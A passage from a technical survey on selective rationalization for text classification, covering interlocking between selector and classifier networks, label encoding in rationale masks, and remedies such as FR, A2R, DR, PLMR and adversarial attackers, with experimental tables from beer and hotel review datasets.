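| Three networks | 0.955 / 0.703 | 0.465 / 0.286 | 0.003 / 0.017 | 0.354 / 0.472 |
| Ordinary classifier with Shapley values | 0.965 / 0.776 | 0.426 / 0.320 | −0.029 / −0.012 | 0.827 / 0.587 |
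| One network, self-training | 0.975 / 0.777 | 0.544 / 0.416 | −0.029 / 0.088 | 0.851 / 0.697 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness here are drops in the correct label's probability, averaged over 19 cut-offs from 5% to 95% of the text.

The single network predicts labels about as well as an ordinary classifier, while the other trained designs lose accuracy. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its slight lead over the ordinary classifier to variation between training runs. The network produces the label and the masks in one pass, whereas Shapley sampling needs hundreds of passes. Training is slower because it involves extra passes and the masks take longer to learn than the labels.

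The last term of the loss helps explain the high comprehensiveness. It penalises a high probability for the correct class once the marked words have faded, which is close to what the score measures. The two-network model has no such term. The overlap with human markings was not achieved with labels alone. Brinner and Zarrieß trained only on labels, but they used human-marked development texts to choose which epoch's network to test.

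### What remains of the guarantee

Unlike in a selector–classifier model, the classifier received the whole text rather than only the selected words, so a word with a mask value near zero may still have affected the prediction.

Brinner and Zarrieß argue that their rationales are faithful because they explain the prediction instead of determining it. The network does compute the label without the mask, so the mask can't pass the label to a classifier. The loss also discourages the misleading explanation in the beer example. If "delicious" causes the high rating and the mask covers only the colour phrase, the remaining text still gets a high rating, so training adds "delicious" to the mask.

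But training only encourages this and doesn't guarantee it for every explanation. The length penalty works against it, and the loss adds no further pressure once the probability falls below the threshold. The altered texts are also unlike those the classifier was trained on, a problem shared by explanations based on blanking out words. On the abstracts, keeping only the top-scoring words lowered the correct label's probability by 0.088 on average, whereas the two-network model showed a slight rise. The drop could come from evidence the mask missed or from the classifier's unfamiliarity with texts full of padding, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

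## When the two networks settle on a poor selection

In joint training, the classifier learns only from the words that the selector passes on. If the selector starts with poor choices, the classifier learns to predict from those. A better selection then gives a higher loss than the poor one because the classifier has never received such words, and the gradient pushes the selector back to its old choices. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Other papers call it degeneration, especially when the selected words are meaningless.

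*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows an extreme case. The selector kept only a hyphen from a long beer review with a low rating for smell, and the classifier correctly predicted a low rating. Early in training, a selector may happen to keep hyphens in negative reviews. The classifier learns that a hyphen means "negative", and the selector then learns to pass on hyphens whenever a review is negative, which amounts to label encoding.

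### Two phrases and a stable mistake

Suppose that the model has to predict whether the rating for look is high or low, and that both are equally common. The selector may keep one phrase per review, either about the colour or about the taste. The colour phrase points to the right label in 90% of reviews. The taste phrase does so in only 75%, because the ratings for taste and look are only partly correlated. A classifier trained on one kind of phrase knows nothing about the other, so it gives each label a probability of one half when it receives the unfamiliar kind. The average cross-entropy is then:

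| | Classifier trained on colour phrases | Classifier trained on taste phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps colour phrases | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Selector keeps taste phrases | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Colour phrases are better than taste phrases once the classifier has learned to use them. But if both networks start with taste phrases, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can reduce the loss by changing alone. If only the selector or only the classifier switches to colour phrases, the loss rises from 0.56 to 0.69. The loss falls to 0.33 only if both switch, but each network's gradient treats the other network as fixed.

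### Why a better gradient estimator is not a cure

Yu and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the selector chooses selection $z$, and let $\ell_\psi(z)$ be the loss of a classifier with parameters $\psi$ on that selection. If the classifier always adapts fully to the selector, the loss for the selector is

$$L^*(\pi)=\min_\psi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z)\,\ell_\psi(z)\Big],$$

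where the average runs over the training texts. For any fixed classifier, the bracket is linear in the selection probabilities. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, meaning that it never sags between two points. Concave functions have their minima at the ends of their range, where the selector always makes the same choice, and more than one end can be a local minimum.

The two classifiers in the table show how this can trap the selector. Let $p$ be the share of reviews in which the selector keeps the colour phrase. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the loss rises from 0.56 to 0.69 with the taste classifier and falls from 0.69 to 0.33 with the colour classifier. The lower of the two losses rises to 0.60 at $p=0.26$, then falls. A selector that starts below 26% ends up keeping only taste phrases, even with an exact gradient.

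A better gradient estimator therefore can't fix interlocking, because the exact gradient already points the wrong way. Yu and colleagues apply this argument to Gumbel-softmax and HardKuma, among other methods. In their beer experiments, HardKuma's overlap with human markings was lower than a policy-gradient model's for palate (46.7 versus 51.0) but slightly higher for smell. Soft masks may help somewhat, but only because they let the classifier receive a little of the unselected words, which changes the objective.

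The theorem allows traps but doesn't prove that a particular dataset has one. If a single classifier could handle both phrases equally well, the loss in the example would fall in a straight line from 0.56 to 0.33, which is still concave, and there would be no trap. In practice, even such a classifier needs time to learn about colour phrases, and the selector has to keep passing them to it while it learns.

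### Causing interlocking on purpose

To test whether this happens in real training, Yu and colleagues first trained the classifier for 10, 15 or 20 epochs on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually describes the beer's appearance. They then trained both networks jointly to predict smell or palate, with a selector that keeps one sentence. Human annotators marked text about these aspects in the first sentence of at most 0.5% of the test reviews. The table gives the standard two-network model's results in per cent.

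| Aspect, epochs on first sentence | Correct predictions | First sentence selected | Overlap with human markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 82.6 | 14.5 | 61.5 |
| Smell, 15 | 80.4 | 31.2 | 49.3 |
| Smell, 20 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 11.0 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 63.9 | 5.5 |
| Palate, 15 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 1.3 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 0.6 |

Without the bad start, the same model predicted 83.8% of palate ratings correctly, with an overlap of 51.0. Interlocking almost completely destroyed the rationales but lowered accuracy by only about eight points, probably because the ratings for look and palate are correlated.

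This starting point was artificial, but ordinary training showed milder signs of the same problem. When Yu and colleagues trained the standard model on smell or palate, it selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs. They saw no severe interlocking for look.

### A second classifier with soft attention

Yu and colleagues propose A2R (attention-to-rationale), which adds a second classifier that is used only during training. The selector gives every word or sentence an attention weight. The second classifier reads the whole text and averages its internal vectors using these weights, while the ordinary classifier receives only the parts with the highest weights. Each classifier minimises its own prediction loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with the other. The selector learns from the second classifier's loss and the penalty.

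In the two-phrase example, a colour phrase with a weight of just 0.1 would still reach the attention classifier. The classifier could learn from it, and the selector could then lower the loss by raising the weight. Yu and colleagues prove that the attention loss is convex under certain conditions, so in those cases it has no local minima worse than the global one.

This does not always help. In one special case the paper analyses, the classifier has enough capacity to recover a word however small its weight. The loss is then the same for all non-zero weights, so on its own it does not push the selector towards the colour phrase.

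A2R's added classifier helped in most of the artificial tests. After 20 epochs on the first sentence, the overlap for smell was 46.3, compared with 11.0 for the standard model. After 10 epochs, the overlap for palate was 45.5, compared with 5.5. But for palate after 20 epochs, A2R did no better than the standard model and selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews. The selector also failed when it learned from the attention loss alone, which in theory should not interlock. Yu and colleagues suspect that the classifier's gradients had become too small to be useful.

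On ordinary beer data, A2R raised the overlap from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, with no real change for look. These gains depend on the set-up, as the comparison in the next section shows. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) also objects that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and that the weight on its added loss has to be tuned. The second objection is minor, since Yu and colleagues found that weights from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well.

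### One encoder for both networks

Folded rationalization (FR) uses the same encoder for the selector and the classifier. The encoder is the main part of each network and turns words into vectors. It first reads the full text, and a small output layer converts its vectors into selection probabilities. The encoder then reads only the selected words, and a second output layer predicts the label. Because the classifier doesn't reuse the vectors from the first pass, it receives no information about unselected words except through the mask.

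Liu and colleagues designed FR after finding that the classifier learns much faster than the selector. In FR the two networks share an encoder, so most of the parameters learn at the same speed. The encoder also has to represent full texts well enough to choose from them, which makes it harder for the classifier to specialise in hyphens.

The paper proves that if training has reached the best possible solution, FR's classifier gives the same output for any two uninformative selections, so it can't use them to tell labels apart. Interlocking is a failure to reach that solution, so the proof doesn't show that FR avoids it.

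The experiments are more convincing. The table shows how much each model's selection overlaps with the words people marked, when all models select about as many words as people did. The A2R figures come from a version that Liu and colleagues built to select words instead of sentences.

| Aspect | Standard model | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| Beer, smell | 58.1 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
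| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 57.4 | 67.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 43.1 | 57.1 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.7 |

FR beats the standard model on all six aspects, whereas A2R does clearly worse than the standard model on two. FR also recovered from the worst artificial start. After 20 epochs of training on the first sentence, its overlap for the palate aspect was 52.9, compared with 0.6 for both other models.

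FR's lead over A2R is less certain when the bad start is shorter. Liu and colleagues report 72.8 for FR and 69.2 for A2R on smell after a bad start of 10 epochs, but the two papers appear to compute the score differently. Applying FR's formula to A2R's printed precision and recall raises A2R's score to 74.3, above FR's.

Liu and colleagues also tried starting with a bad selector. They trained it to keep or drop the first word depending on the label, then trained it jointly with a new classifier. When this selector signalled the label correctly about 75% of the time, the standard model ended up more accurate than FR (87.6% against 84.8%) but with far worse rationales (an overlap of 8.8 against 51.0).

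*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) rates FR as the most effective of several remedies for degeneration. It also cites a 2022 argument that the problem is more complex than researchers had thought, and that some of these remedies can't guarantee that degeneration won't occur.

### A slower classifier

A simpler remedy is to give the classifier a lower learning rate than the selector, so that it doesn't adapt too closely to the selector's first choices. In the *FR* experiments, the standard model produced its best rationales when the classifier's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

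Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, turn this observation into a method called DR and explain it using the classifier's Lipschitz constant. This is the largest ratio between a change in the classifier's output and the change in its input that caused it. Take one selection from a negative text and one from a positive text, and let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the classifier's errors on them. Its outputs then differ by $1-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$, so a classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$ can produce them only if the distance $d$ between the two selections satisfies

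$$d\;\geq\;\frac{1-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2}{L}.$$

With errors of 0.1 each, the selections must be at least 0.08 apart if the constant is 10, and at least 0.4 apart if it is 2. In hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that random selections from positive and negative reviews were much closer together than human-marked ones. A classifier with a small constant therefore can't predict well from meaningless words, so the selector has to find better ones.

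To check this, Liu and colleagues limited the constant directly with spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights. On beer reviews, the overlap rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but accuracy fell by 0.8 to 5.4 points. DR sets no fixed limit and relies on the lower learning rate to keep the constant small. They report that DR clearly improves the standard model and outperforms several more elaborate methods.

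DR is probably the first remedy to try, because it changes one setting and adds no new network. The best ratio of learning rates must still be found by experiment. The theory is about distances between selections, so it gives no protection against settling on a phrase that is informative but second-best. In the two-phrase example, positive and negative taste phrases may be as far apart as positive and negative colour phrases.

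### Several selectors

*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains several selectors with one classifier. Each selector starts from different random parameters and has its own learning rate. The classifier receives each selector's choice separately, and training minimises the average loss. Because the selectors differ at first, the classifier learns from a wider range of words. Liu and colleagues expect the selectors to agree by the end of training, so the finished model keeps only one and takes no longer to run than a standard model with a single selector.

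Their analysis treats the early phase as a vote among the selectors. Suppose each selector independently starts with the better phrase with probability 0.6, and the classifier learns to favour whichever phrase most selectors offer. The worse phrase then wins 40% of the time with one selector, 35% with three, 32% with five and 27% with nine.

This result requires a starting probability above one half. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable assumption because the true evidence appears with the label more often than misleading text does. But if the probability is only 0.4, the worse phrase wins 73% of the time with nine selectors, compared with 60% with one. Adding selectors therefore helps when a single selector might start badly by chance, but not when the dataset makes the worse phrase easier to find. On beer and hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues report that their method improves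 overlap by up to 20.9% over earlier methods.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier remedies only lessen interlocking. Their method, GenSPP, trains the two networks separately. It replaces joint gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. They report better results than several competitors on one synthetic and one real dataset. FRESH also trains its networks separately. REKD gives the selector a teacher's choices to copy, so the selector no longer depends entirely on its own classifier.

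### Why pretrained encoders can make it worse

Most of the experiments above used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a fairly small kind of recurrent network. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained transformers selected worse words than GRUs did. The table gives the overlap between the selected words and human markings for smell on the original beer reviews, whose ratings are strongly correlated. G-RAT is a design that guides the selector with an additional network.

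| Method | One-layer GRU | Three-layer GRU | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

FR with BERT scores lower than the standard model with a one-layer GRU. Size alone doesn't explain the lower score, since three GRU layers do better than one.

Yuan and colleagues also counted failures, meaning correct predictions where the selector found few of the human-marked words and much of what it kept was articles, prepositions, punctuation and the like. With BERT, between 12% and 70% of the test reviews failed, depending on the thresholds. The upper figure is too pessimistic because it uses a threshold of only 30% for such tokens, which many sensible English phrases meet. The lower figure uses a threshold of 50% and is more informative.

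They think this happens because BERT makes the words of a text too similar. By the last layer, each word's vector contains much of the same context, so the selector can't easily distinguish a useful word from a comma, while the classifier is powerful enough to predict from almost anything it receives. To test this, they measured how much the word vectors within a text vary in six pretrained models, and found much less variation in the last layer than in the others. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the measure also falls if all the vectors become shorter.

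PLMR splits one pretrained model into a selector and a classifier. In the 12-layer version of BERT, the first seven layers form the selector and the last five form the classifier. The last two selector layers each discard some words, which then stop influencing the rest. During training, the classifier also predicts from the full text, and an added loss term encourages its predictions from the selected words to be at least as good.

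In a comparison where every method used BERT and selected 10% of the words, the overlap was:

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| A2R | 34.3 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| PLMR without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

PLMR does nearly as well without the full-text training, so most of the improvement comes from the new selector. In another comparison, PLMR beat the best GRU models, with an overlap of 70.0 against 63.9 for look when about 10% of the words were selected. PLMR scored 56.8 in one table and 70.0 in the other at almost the same selection rate, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up. Larger pretrained models brought no further gain. At a selection rate of about 20%, six models scored between 87.5 and 89.3 for look, and BERT-large came slightly below BERT-base.

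Anyone who copies this design should check what the classifier receives. In the paper's formula, the classifier takes the selected words of the original text, but BERT's last five layers were pretrained to take the seventh layer's output. If the selected words enter as seventh-layer vectors, those vectors carry information about the discarded words into the classifier. The word-replacement test described earlier would reveal this leak.

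Dai and Goebel found that larger networks lost less accuracy from selection than smaller ones. The two findings are compatible, because a powerful classifier can be accurate even when the selected words are poor evidence.

### Warning signs

A selector that keeps nothing or everything has usually failed, so it helps to plot the selection rate for each text as well as the average. An average of 10% could come from a selector that keeps all of one text in ten and none of the others. A length target can also hide the problem, since a selector that always picks the first sentence may meet the target perfectly. Listing the most frequently selected words and their positions takes a few minutes and would reveal whether the selector is picking hyphens or first sentences, as described above. This check is most useful in the early epochs, when lowering the classifier's learning rate can still help.

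If the outcome depends on which words the selector picks first, different random seeds will lead to different stable selections. The wide spread of policy-gradient results in the FRESH comparison fits this pattern. A builder should train with at least five seeds and compare the selected words as well as the accuracy, because two runs can predict equally well from different parts of the text. Agreement between seeds is reassuring but not conclusive, because every run may settle on the same poor selection.

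In the two-phrase example, the classifier that learned only from taste phrases would ignore the colour phrase in a complete review, and its loss would stay at 0.56. An ordinary classifier trained on complete reviews could reach 0.33 or less. A large gap between the two losses suggests that the selector has left out useful evidence, but it could also mean that the classifier does badly on texts ten times as long as those it trained on.

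Retraining can distinguish between these explanations. One new classifier learns from the selector's own choices, and another learns from different selections of the same length, such as the snippets that FRESH produces. If the alternative snippets give a lower loss on development data, the original networks have settled on a poor selection. This test needs no human markings, and it lets a classifier adapt to the alternative snippets, which did not happen during joint training.

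## When the selection itself gives away the label

Suppose a selector keeps "the" from every positive beer review and the final full stop from every negative one. Nearly all reviews contain both, so neither is evidence about the beer. The classifier still predicts perfectly, because it receives "the" only from positive reviews. In this failure, called label encoding, the selector predicts the label from the whole text and passes it on through its choice of token.

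Trained models can come close to this. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* shows a review rated positive for look, from which a standard two-network model selected only a full stop. According to the paper, this example was chosen because it is striking.

In the previous section, the networks settled on hyphens because of a poor start, but label encoding can also be the best solution under the objective. The colour phrase in that section's two-phrase example had a cross-entropy of 0.33. If it is six words long, the penalty weights used earlier add 0.003. The code of "the" and full stop has a cross-entropy of 0 and a penalty of at most 0.0015. Both are lower, so better training would only make the networks reach this code more reliably.

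### How few words a code needs

Jethani and colleagues prove this for methods that train both networks jointly. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than input features (such as words or pixels), and that the penalty rises with every selected feature. Under these assumptions, the best possible selector keeps at most one feature per example.

In the proof, the selector encodes the label in the mask. With $D$ features, there are $1+D$ masks that keep at most one feature, counting the empty mask. If there are $K$ classes and $K \leq D$, the selector can assign a different mask to each class. It then classifies the input itself and outputs the mask for that class, and the classifier maps the mask back to the class. Any solution that keeps more features has a higher penalty and, at best, the same prediction loss. Therefore, if no single word determines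 a text's label, the best selector has to encode the label in the mask.

A second lemma covers the usual case, in which the label is uncertain. The selector can assign a different mask to each level of confidence. A 145-word review has 10,586 masks that keep at most two words, so the selector can convey its confidence in very fine steps.

These counts assume that the classifier's input shows which positions the selector kept. If the model deletes the unselected words and closes the gaps, the code has to use the words themselves, as the code with "the" and the full stop does.

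Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select one of the 784 pixels in each image. Its classifier identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A second classifier had been trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it couldn't have learned which pixel positions L2X used to signal each digit. It identified 11.4% correctly from the same selections, close to the 10% or so expected from guessing.

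### Evidence that only steers the selection

A selection can look sensible but omit a decisive feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain whose blood is tested for troponin, a sign of heart injury. A heart scan best predicts whether a patient will die if the troponin value is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The classifier can then infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives, so the explanation can leave out the troponin value.

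They call such an input a control flow feature and prove that the best selector leaves it out. The proof compares a selector that passes on both the branching feature and the features that matter on that branch with one that leaves out the branching feature. If each branch uses a different set of features, the set itself identifies the branch. Both selectors then allow equally good predictions, but the second has the lower penalty.

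In three artificial datasets with one branching feature, the jointly trained methods selected that feature in 24% to 62% of examples, whereas the lemma predicts 0%. The feature mattered in every example. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference between the results and the prediction to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a budget large enough to include the feature without penalty.

### Why changing the gradient method doesn't help

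Both lemmas concern the optimum of the objective, and neither depends on how training gets there. Policy gradients and continuous relaxations therefore share the problem. The digit experiment supports this, because its three jointly trained methods use different gradient estimators:

| Method | Gradient for the selector | Accuracy, own classifier | Accuracy, classifier trained on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
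| L2X | continuous relaxation | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | policy gradient | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | policy gradient, with a relaxation to reduce noise | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | same as BASE-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

BASE-X and REAL-X use the same gradient estimator and length penalty. They differ in how the classifier trains, as explained below, and this changes the last column by 30 points. The INVASE figure is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues think INVASE trained poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit.

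Masks with fractional values allow more messages than binary masks, but this does little to make encoding a yes-or-no label easier, because the label needs only two messages. If the classifier can distinguish ten nonzero strengths, the number of masks that keep at most one of 145 words rises from 146 to 1,451.

A more worrying problem is that a selector using fractional masks can encode the label in how strongly it selects a word, as in the earlier example of "beer" at 0.9 or 0.3. Such a code may also be easier to learn. Even a slight difference in strength between positive and negative reviews helps the classifier, and gradient descent can widen it gradually, whereas a hard mask has to swap one word for another. Random noise in the mask makes this harder by blurring small differences.

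The experiments don't show how much fractional mask values matter for encoding the label. Encoding clearly doesn't require them, because it also occurs with INVASE and BASE-X, which train on hard masks. L2X trains on fractional masks, but it also differs from those two methods in other ways.

### What users read into a highlight

A rationale consisting of "the" will not mislead anyone for long. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* focuses more on selections that look reasonable. People usually highlight part of a text either to summarise it and then decide based on the summary, or to point to the evidence for a decision they have already made. Users who see a model's highlights assume that the model has done one of these things.

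The text that a selector–classifier model highlights need not summarise what mattered or be the evidence behind the decision. If a dominant selector decides from "delicious" but passes on only the colour phrase, the phrase does neither, even though it is all the classifier received. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a correct account of cause and effect inside the model isn't enough, and that the model must also have behaved as its highlights lead people to expect.

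They propose a different order, in which the model first predicts from the full text, then selects words to support that prediction, and finally checks that these words alone lead to the same prediction. This is similar to how people cite evidence. However, a classifier trained on the selector's choices could pass the check by treating the selection as a code for the label, so the check is informative only if the classifier has learned what the words mean from some other source.

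### A definition of encoding

For years the literature described encoding mainly through examples. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it through conditional dependence. Let $x_s$ be the words in a selection $s$, and let $E_s$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly that selection and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur, the label still depends on $E_s$ once the words are known:

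$$P(y \mid x_s,\, E_s=1) \;\neq\; P(y \mid x_s).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given that the text contains the selected words. The left-hand side also conditions on the selector having picked them. In the opening example, the right-hand side is 0.5 because half of all reviews containing "the" are positive, and the left-hand side is 1 because the selector keeps "the" only in positive reviews.

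The definition also covers less obvious cases. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, that "nice" occurs in all positive reviews and 60% of negative ones, and that "dull" occurs in all negative reviews and 60% of positive ones. A review containing "nice" is then positive with probability $1/1.6=0.625$. A selector that has access to the label could keep "nice" from positive reviews and "dull" from negative ones. Its choices look like good evidence, but a review from which it selects "nice" is now certain to be positive, so this selector encodes too.

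A selector can encode the label without working it out. Suppose a selector keeps "nice" if the review contains it and otherwise keeps "dull". If it keeps "dull", the review doesn't contain "nice" and must be negative, although the presence of "dull" alone would make a negative label only 62.5% likely. Most selectors that use the whole text will probably encode a little in this sense, so a better question than whether a model encodes is how much it does.

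The problem isn't limited to models with two networks. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations generated by a large language model encode.

### A third network for the unselected words

If the selector passes on only "the", all the real evidence remains in the rest of the review. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, introduced the complement classifier described earlier to prevent this. With $L_p$ as the loss of the ordinary classifier and $L_c$ as that of the complement classifier, the selector incurs an extra penalty of

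$$\max(0,\; L_p-L_c+h).$$

The penalty is zero once the unselected words predict worse than the selected ones by at least the margin $h$.

Suppose the margin is 0.3. With the code of "the" and full stop, $L_p$ is 0, and the complement classifier has nearly the whole review and a loss of perhaps 0.05, so the penalty is 0.25. If the selector keeps the colour phrase instead, $L_p$ is 0.33. If the rest of the review is then uninformative, $L_c$ is 0.69 and the penalty is 0. At a weight of 1, the total is 0.25 for the code and 0.33 for the phrase, so the selector still does better with the code. The phrase has the lower total only when the weight is above about 1.3, so adding the third network isn't enough without tuning the weight.

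Yu and colleagues prove that a selection is optimal if it is short, is sufficient to predict the label, and leaves too little for the complement classifier to predict it from the remaining words. But such a selection can still contain a code. The selector could keep the colour phrase and add "the" for one label or a full stop for the other. The complement classifier forces the selector to include the evidence, but the ordinary classifier can still ignore the colour phrase and predict the label from the code.

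### Telling the selector the predicted label

The same paper tests a second change, which Yu and colleagues call introspection. An ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives this prediction as an additional input. They intend this to help the selector find words that support the right label, but they point out that on its own it makes encoding the label easier, because the selector no longer has to work it out.

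They tested both changes with policy gradients on three tasks. In the first, the model receives the full beer review, keeps 10% of the words, and predicts whether the look rating is high. In the second, it receives only the sentences about look and keeps eight words on average. In the third, it names the relation between two marked words in a sentence and keeps six words on average. All figures are percentages.

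| Model | Full reviews: accuracy / precision | Look sentences: accuracy from selected / unselected words | Relations: accuracy from selected / unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 82.1 / 86.1 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 73.5 / 36.8 |
| With complement classifier | 83.5 / 86.5 | 82.9 / 73.2 | 75.0 / 30.9 |
| With predicted label | 87.1 / 68.4 | 87.0 / 85.8 | 75.2 / 56.6 |
| With both | 86.2 / 85.7 | 85.3 / 73.6 | 76.2 / 29.1 |

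With only the predicted label added, accuracy rises almost to the level of the full text (87.6% on full reviews), but precision drops by almost 18 points. On the look sentences, the unselected words predict nearly as well as the selected ones, as one would expect if the selector encodes the label in its choice of words instead of selecting the evidence. From one review that compared a beer to swamp water, this model kept ". looks", "no" and "no", while the model with both changes kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

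The complement classifier undoes most of this damage. It does much less for the standard model, where accuracy from the unselected words falls by only 1.4 points on the look sentences. Even with both changes, accuracy from the unselected words is 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for a classifier that receives nothing. Eight words may be too few to hold all the evidence.

It is also unclear why the model with both changes is more accurate than the one with only the complement classifier (86.2% against 83.5%). The predicted label may help the selector find better evidence, or the selection may still encode some of that label for the classifier. Accuracy and precision can't distinguish between these explanations.

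In a further test, people read only the unselected words and guessed the sentiment. They were right 63.5% of the time for the two-network model and 58.0% for the model with both changes. They also said they couldn't tell more often for the model with both changes (54.0% against 43.5%). This confirms that its unselected words contained less evidence of the sentiment, but it doesn't show what the classifier used.

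### Selecting evidence for each class

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train separate selectors to find evidence for each label. For the label "positive", one selector picks supporting words from positive reviews, and a second picks them from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives the selected words and predicts which kind of review they came from. The first selector is trained to make that prediction right, and the second to make it wrong. The label "negative" has its own set of three networks.

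This defeats the simple code because if the first selector selects "the" from positive reviews, the rival can select "the" from negative ones, and the discriminator can't tell them apart. The first selector does better by selecting words that are rarer in negative reviews. If "gorgeous" occurs in 10% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones, the first selector can select it ten times as often as the rival can.

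The paper proves this for a simplified case that treats a text as an unordered collection of words, each occurring and being selected independently given the label. The rival's best response is then to match the first selector's rate for each word, as far as the word's frequency in negative reviews allows. In real text, words depend on one another and their order matters, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. The result also describes the optimum, which networks trained with opposing objectives don't always reach.

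On beer reviews with about 10% of the words selected, the method overlapped with human markings more than a two-network model did for look (59.9 versus 56.2) and palate (50.9 versus 47.5), but less for smell (40.1 versus 57.3). Chang and colleagues suspect the lower smell score arose because people had marked passages with mixed opinions, while the method picks only one side. They didn't measure encoding directly.

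The method also gives a different kind of explanation. It shows a user the case for each label, which may well be useful, but not why the model preferred one of them. For one positive review of a beer's look, it offered a passage about the frothy head as evidence for the positive label and "really light body like water" as evidence against it, though the second phrase is about how the beer feels rather than how it looks.

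### An attacker that searches for codes

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* starts from the same distinction as Puli and colleagues. A word can be independent of the label in the data and still become correlated with it in the selected texts, because the selector decides which words to take from which reviews. This can happen even when the original data has no misleading correlations.

The paper demonstrates the risk with a selector for the smell task that was trained only on the length and switch penalties and picked about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A classifier trained on these random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, which suggests that the selections contained little real evidence.

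The 95% figure mostly reflects accidental patterns that the first classifier memorised from the training data, since it did poorly on validation reviews. The selector had not trained on the labels, so it could not have encoded them in its selections. The experiment does show how such a code could begin. A classifier readily treats meaningless patterns as evidence of the label, and in joint training the selector would then learn to supply them. The 58% figure may also be too low, because a classifier trained on full reviews may do badly on fragments.

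The proposed remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words from each review to make the classifier predict the wrong label. If the classifier has learned that "the" means "positive", the attacker can fool it by picking "the" from a negative review. A classifier that relies on real praise is harder to fool, because negative reviews often contain none. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks, and teaches the classifier to give each label a probability of one half when it receives the attacker's words.

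A negative review may contain some genuine praise, and the attacker will then teach the classifier to doubt it. The paper calculates where this ends. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews that contain a phrase and $P_2$ the share of negative ones. If the selector always picks the phrase from positive reviews and the attacker always picks it from negative ones, the classifier's confidence that it means "positive" settles at

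$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}.$$

This confidence is at least 0.75 for any phrase that is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The paper presents this as reassurance that real evidence survives, but "the" meets the same condition. It is equally common in both, so its confidence also settles at 0.75, and the classifier still gets every label right from the code.

The attacker raises the code's cross-entropy from 0 to 0.29. A phrase that occurs in every positive review and a tenth of negative ones has a confidence of 0.95 and a cross-entropy of 0.05. Selecting such a phrase therefore gives a lower cross-entropy than using the code, provided that the selector finds one during training. The selector may still use the code if every available phrase is weaker than this.

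In practice the method seems to work better than this worst case. Against standard models, the attacker nearly always managed to flip the prediction. After training with the method, it succeeded only about half the time, whereas a surviving code would have let it succeed almost always. With about 10% of the words selected, the overlap with human markings improved as follows:

| Aspect | Standard model: without / with attacker | FR: without / with attacker |
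|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 48.8 / 57.8 | 50.8 / 57.7 |
| Beer, smell | 63.7 / 66.6 | 64.2 / 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 / 62.0 | 60.2 / 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 / 51.7 | 57.1 / 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 / 47.1 | 44.8 / 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 / 36.4 | 38.7 / 39.4 |

The gains are consistent, but all the text experiments used a single random seed. These models vary a lot between seeds, so the smaller gains for FR could be due to chance.

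### A classifier trained on random masks

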